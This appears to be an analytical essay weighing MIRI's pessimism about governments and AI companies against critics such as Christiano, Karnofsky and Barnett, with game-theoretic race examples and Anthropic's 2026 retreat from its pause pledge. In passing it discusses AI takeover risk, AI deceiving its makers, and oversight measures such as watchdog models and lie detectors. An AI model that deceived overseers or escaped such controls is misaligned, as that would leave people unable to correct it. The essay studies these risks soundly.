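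The same problem can arise between two companies that can each halt or race. In an example with invented numbers, if both halt, each keeps a business worth $50 billion. If one races alone, there is a 30% chance that its AI kills everyone and a 70% chance that it wins a market worth $100 billion and leaves its rival with nothing. If both race, their haste raises the chance that AI kills everyone to 40%, and if they survive, each has an even chance of winning the market.

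Suppose also that the companies count a catastrophe as zero, the same as going bankrupt. Racing against a rival that has halted is worth 0.7 × $100 billion, or $70 billion, which is more than the $50 billion each company would get if both halted. Racing against a rival that is also racing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $30 billion, which is more than the zero a company would get by halting alone. So both race and expect $30 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each by halting. A company will keep a promise to halt only if breaking it costs more than $20 billion.

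The result changes if each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of $100 billion. Racing alone is now worth $70 billion − $30 billion, or $40 billion, so a company that trusts its rival to halt will halt too. A company that expects its rival to race will still race, because it expects to lose $10 billion by racing and $30 billion by halting. Both racing is now a bad Nash equilibrium in the book's sense. Inspections that let each company see that the other has halted might be enough to get them out of it.

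Miller thought the first version was closer to the truth for private firms. He compared their investors to someone betting on a horse after reading that the world will end if it loses, because the bet will either pay off or stop mattering. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, was more hopeful. She said Germany would have profited from getting the atomic bomb first, but nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, so there is "a lot of incentive to try and solve the problem together". Her argument works only if those racing to build AI believe the danger is real. Yudkowsky's book did not yet exist, so neither was applying it, and the comparison with its bad equilibria is a reader's inference.

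### Why there may be no fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), published a month before *Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that people will not agree on when AGI is close. It opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

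Yudkowsky's explanation is that people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But people leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because experts could always dispute what an impressive new result meant.

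Yudkowsky points out that even inventors have misjudged how close they were to succeeding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. Others were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave even odds of it happening within 44 years. Because the answers depended so much on the wording, such forecasts are a poor basis for deciding when to act.

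These cases show only that a clear signal may not come in time. Yudkowsky relies on what he calls the law of continued failure to argue that institutions would waste one that did. He reasons that a country incompetent enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number stored as plain text will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would not have made the mistake to begin with. He concludes that "the same system and incentives won’t produce correct outputs" after an uncertain sign that AGI is near. This follows the book's reasoning that new information will not fix a failure caused by incentives.

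This is too strong as a law, as the fall in central-line infections at American hospitals shows. But the hospitals had years to improve, and each death left the rest of the system intact. Under Yudkowsky's technical assumptions, AGI developers would have neither advantage.

### Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

A warning could also come as a disaster that people survive. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how governments respond to such a warning. In early 2021 he had told fellow effective altruists to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risk, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which, in the sense that worries its critics, means altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease.

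Soares thought a ban on the research should have been easy. The pandemic had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, governments pay for many of the laboratories, and the only force behind the research was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it’s cool and might be helpful". Yet by late 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban, and the American government was still funding the research. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

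He considered two replies. One was that AI may need only small and imprecise government action, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that the advisers who wanted a ban may have been too junior, and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with this, but asked why sensible people should have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

Soares doesn't describe the failed campaigns, as one of his readers complained, so it is hard to tell whether governments refused a serious request or barely heard one. A ban also has to define what it covers. *Gain-of-function research*, published by ASBMB, the American society for biochemists, quotes a researcher who says that "no one knows exactly what counts" and that people therefore disagree about what to oversee. Regulators may have the same trouble defining dangerous AI. The US government did eventually move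 towards restrictions. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump preparing to crack down on virology research. That weakens the claim that a warning shot changes nothing, but one country acting years later is far from the worldwide ban Soares had in mind.

The example also fits the book imperfectly. If few people profit from the research, strong bad incentives cannot have blocked a ban. The officials who could have imposed one may have had little to gain from it, which is another of the book's causes, but Soares does not make that argument. He simply infers from one failure that a harder task will fail too.

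### How much depends on the institutions?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, suggested that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, and that it seemed overconfident because sociology is hard to predict. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) that MIRI needs only weak claims about society. One is that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts to match a problem's importance and difficulty. Bensinger could doubt that governments would do something much harder than they had ever done without knowing how they would act.

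Yudkowsky took the same side in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When asked whether technical or social problems made the outlook so grim, he answered "Technical difficulties". He said that even a few well-coordinated projects could not stop others from building AGI within months or years.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert suggested that if the outcome depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will respond, then nobody should be nearly certain of doom. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his largest reasons for hope. But he thought that even if a panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055, the result would probably be catastrophe, because somebody would still have to solve alignment. His answer is sound if alignment is as hard as he believes. If it is only moderately hard, an extra twenty years could be enough to solve it, and the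 forecast would depend on the political questions he hoped to avoid.

### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI first tried to do the neglected work itself. Yudkowsky explains in the book that MIRI relied on individual donations and stayed outside academia so that its staff would not have to compete for journal publications. This is the clearest case of MIRI basing a decision on the book's analysis. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI moved that year from studying strategy to technical research. It hoped that an adequate project would eventually use such research to build a limited, aligned AGI and end the immediate danger.

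By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their alignment research had failed. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post on the six dimensions, Bensinger explained that the work was producing results too slowly for the time they thought was left. *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) described a call for an "off-switch" and a proposal for the United States to lead an international alliance to halt progress. Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for a halt to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

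Bensinger's essay quotes an earlier exchange in which Yudkowsky dismissed deep cooperation between the United States and China before any AI disaster as something that "has never happened". MIRI now asks for something very similar, which looks odd given how little its people trusted governments.

MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments. Bensinger had put the underlying position more bluntly: "We’re almost certainly screwed, whatever we do", unless humanity gets its act together in a massive way, which it should therefore try to do. MIRI can consistently favour agreements it thinks will probably fail if every alternative looks worse.

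A halt would also be less demanding for governments than alignment. Officials would have to judge only whether anyone was still building the AI, not whether a company had made it safe. In remarks a reader quoted under Soares's essay, Yudkowsky accepted that control might be more feasible if only a few suppliers can make the chips, just as scarce uranium and difficult centrifuges helped to limit nuclear weapons. But he pointed out that bombs, unlike AI, do not produce "streams of gold" for their owners, and that better software keeps reducing the hardware an AI system needs. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore become harder to enforce each year, which is why MIRI wants to stop the research as well.

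## Does the record so far bear out MIRI's expectation?

MIRI's campaign for a halt can succeed only if governments do far better than MIRI used to expect. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky made much the same case in earnest in *AGI Ruin* two months later.

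A new law or a company's safety policy is evidence that people are trying, but whether they are trying hard enough depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows. MIRI's main claim is that institutions will fall short, so a weak law does not refute it. This makes the claim hard to test. If MIRI is right that the first serious failure will be fatal, conclusive evidence would come too late to be useful.

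Weaker evidence is available now, but an event supports MIRI's view only if its critics thought the event less likely than MIRI did. Suppose MIRI gave a 90% chance that a leading company would drop a safety pledge under competitive pressure, and a critic gave 30%. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should be 75% confident in MIRI's after the company drops the pledge (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If the critic had given 70%, that person should be only 56% confident. These numbers are invented, but the second case is closer to the real dispute, because several of MIRI's best-known critics also have a low opinion of institutions.

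### Critics who expect institutions to do badly

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts much of MIRI's pessimism about society. He thinks there may be no fire alarm, and that even if everyone agreed AI was dangerous, the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He also notes that countries have often failed to coordinate when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller than it is with AI.

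Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is technical. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often treats this as if they could learn nothing from earlier failures. Researchers can study small-scale examples of alignment failure and test remedies on them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and see how far they fall short. However, a company can sell a useful AI system without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do this work. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

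He also thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will be able to greatly speed up alignment research too. Aligned systems could also use up the "free energy" (in roughly the book's sense) that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that alignment is very hard. MIRI failed to find a formula for making an AI accept correction, but MIRI is small, and Christiano doubts it could solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He challenged Yudkowsky to make predictions that would show his intuitions were better than other people's. He also criticised Yudkowsky's earlier expectation that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The difference also matters for politics, because governments can see and regulate a large industry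 much more easily than a hidden project.

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expects society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire". The title alludes to "death with dignity", the strategy in Yudkowsky's April Fool's post. Karnofsky predicts that companies will game safety standards and that even the best of them will employ reckless people. But he thinks most successful human ventures look this bad up close, including the eradication of smallpox. A bed net can have gaping holes and still keep someone from catching malaria. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

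Karnofsky suggests some measures that might work. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves, if only to avoid lawsuits. Karnofsky admits that it is easy to name ways these measures could fail. One of his readers thought he expected too much from luck, because the inventors of powerful technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the long-term effects. Social media companies, for instance, made little effort to address the harm their products might do to society.

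Karnofsky was hopeful partly because companies in 2023 trained their models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. He guessed that companies would later rely more on rewarding results, which he considered more dangerous. They did so in 2024, when they began to release models trained to reason through problems at length.

Some evidence supports Christiano's view that developers can learn as they go. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that its systems were essentially chat programs in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks. The company could therefore practise on weaker versions of the problem. But its example of biological weapons shows the limits of such practice. Its models passed most of the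 quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not settle whether they were dangerous. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This moderately favours Christiano over anyone who thinks early systems can teach developers nothing. It does not show that they will learn fast enough.

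### Barnett's forecast about governments

Matthew Barnett was much more hopeful about politics. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI often assume an "inattentive humanity" that won't regulate it until too late. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain was holding an international summit, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, all while AI's economic effects were still tiny. Barnett thought the new language models had prompted these responses, not lobbying by people already worried about AI.

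Barnett connected the assumption to a scenario that Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, in which a small team in a basement builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Yudkowsky expected the resulting intelligence explosion to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", so governments would have no chance to notice it and could hardly regulate it. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz says that MIRI no longer relies on it, citing an argument by MIRI's Max Harms that a sudden leap is not a "key plank" of its case.

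Barnett predicted that rules would become stricter as AI improved. He reasoned that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, that AI's abilities would grow visibly over years, and that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, a regulator might require a company to question a model after altering its internal settings, or to check its answers with a separate lie-detecting model.

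Barnett was not confident that AI rules would be good, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed ones than about a failure to regulate. In 1998, Congress passed a copyright law with strong bipartisan support that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who were not infringing copyright.

The American government's actions since then have given Barnett's prediction little support. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly", that priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. It still thought effective government action was achievable, but said this was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable", which is close to a denial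 of Barnett's prediction. Anthropic was explaining why it had loosened its own policy, so it had a motive to stress governments' slowness. But Trump's revocation of the order also counts against the prediction.

Other governments did more. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to require leading developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that companies' voluntary safety policies served as a foundation for these rules. The first of those policies dated only from 2023, and a society that was ignoring these risks would not have turned them into law so quickly.

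The evidence fairly strongly favours Barnett over the old basement scenario on whether governments would pay attention at all, but it is much weaker on whether they would do enough. A duty to publish a safety plan is easier to meet than a duty to show that a model is safe, and MIRI would expect governments to choose the easier one. Barnett can answer that first steps are usually modest and that his deadline is still years away.

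### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition between companies is a sharper test of MIRI's expectation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards for any model that passed certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold.

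Anthropic hoped the policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to be safer. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. One company would probably find it difficult or impossible to introduce the most demanding safeguards alone, but Anthropic expected the world to see the danger clearly by the time those safeguards were needed.

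On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who similarly said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

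Anthropic's explanation closely matches the race between two companies that each count a catastrophe as a real loss but do not trust the other to stop. A company that cared only about market share could give the same explanation, so it does not show which kind of company Anthropic is.

The thresholds also failed to work as an alarm. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because its models sometimes came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. The company introduced the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that experts would always be able to dispute what an impressive result meant. Anthropic had designed the thresholds in advance, wanted to act on them and had full access to the models, yet it still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed them.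 That is good evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, though Christiano had largely agreed with the prediction.

Other parts of the episode support the critics. To meet its own rules, Anthropic built better filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. If Yudkowsky meant that nobody would make a serious effort, this is evidence against his view.

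Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic will also set safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grade its own progress. It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026, according to its list of versions. Whatever those revisions changed, a company that can rewrite its rules so often is much less constrained by them than it would be by a law.

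Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The earlier policy did produce safeguards, so some of them went too far in concluding that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. But before Anthropic reached the levels at which stopping might have become necessary, it gave up its promise to stop and kept the parts of the policy it could manage. This is strong evidence for MIRI's view over that of anyone who expected voluntary promises to hold back a race, but only weak evidence for it over the views of Christiano and Karnofsky, who expected institutions to perform badly anyway.

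Scott Aaronson had described this kind of failure before it happened. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), written while he worked at OpenAI, he contrasted an "Orthodox" branch of AI safety, led by Yudkowsky and MIRI, with a "Reform" branch that included himself. He said the Orthodox feared an AI that went from seeming harmless to murderous within hours or days. Reformers worried most about a "slow-moving trainwreck", in which informed people see the danger decades ahead but cannot line up everyone's incentives to prevent it. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this timescale was unfair to the Orthodox, since even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months.

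Aaronson's trainwreck resembles the bad equilibria of *Inadequate Equilibria* more than a sudden takeover does. He disagreed with MIRI mainly about how to make progress. In slides for a 2023 talk, he argued that a science usually needs either data or a clear mathematical theory as an outside check on researchers' mistakes. Alignment had neither until very recently, but he thought experiments on existing AI systems could now supply the data. Kokotajlo agreed that feedback was scarce, but he doubted that studying an image generator's failures would show how to align an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Aaronson also said that the Orthodox saw little value in appealing to the public, but MIRI's later campaign has made that description out of date.

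### Small steps or a halt

How people should respond to a slow disaster depends on how much modest measures can help. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain and looking for the least bad gradual solutions. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30%. They want to keep AI companies honest, study how AI systems form goals, and help responsible companies "like Anthropic" stay in the race. They expect that when dangerous systems are closer, they will understand the threat better and have more public support for dealing with it.

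Alexander puts MIRI's own estimate at around 95–99%, though he says its staff are cagey about the figure. In his account, MIRI thinks following the gradual plan is like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. It thinks any achievable gains in regulation, research and corporate responsibility are orders of magnitude too small, and it doesn't expect a warning clear enough to make waiting safe.

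Mowshowitz calls the choice between these strategies "a math problem". Suppose the risk is 95%, and a set of modest rules would lower it to 94%, while a worldwide halt would lower it to 35%. A campaign for the halt with a 5% chance of success would lower the risk by 3 points on average, compared with 1 point for the rules. Now suppose the risk is 20%, and the rules would lower it to 15%, while a halt would lower it to 5%. The same campaign would then lower the risk by less than 1 point on average, compared with 5 points for the rules. These numbers are invented too, but they show why Alexander and MIRI can look at the same weak law and draw opposite conclusions. If the campaign had only a 1% chance of success, the rules would be the better choice even when the risk is 95%.

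Clara Collier's Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think MIRI's chances are poor. In their view, MIRI rejects valuable work in favour of policies that governments can't implement and that would wreck the global economy if they did. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a more technical objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He argues that there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk as AI advances from today's systems to superintelligence, and that most effort should go into using those opportunities.

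One defence of MIRI's position is that it doesn't require near-certainty of ruin. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book's claim is much stronger. He knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. His point about the book is fair, but a 10% chance of ruin could still justify slowing down if governments could agree to it.

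Anthropic's change of policy is also a problem for Alexander's side. A responsible company can stay in the race and still be unable to slow it, and Anthropic now says the strongest safeguards in its old policy might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that an AI model cannot currently be protected against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably require help from the national security community. So even the gradual plan eventually requires governments to cooperate on something difficult, though much less than MIRI asks.
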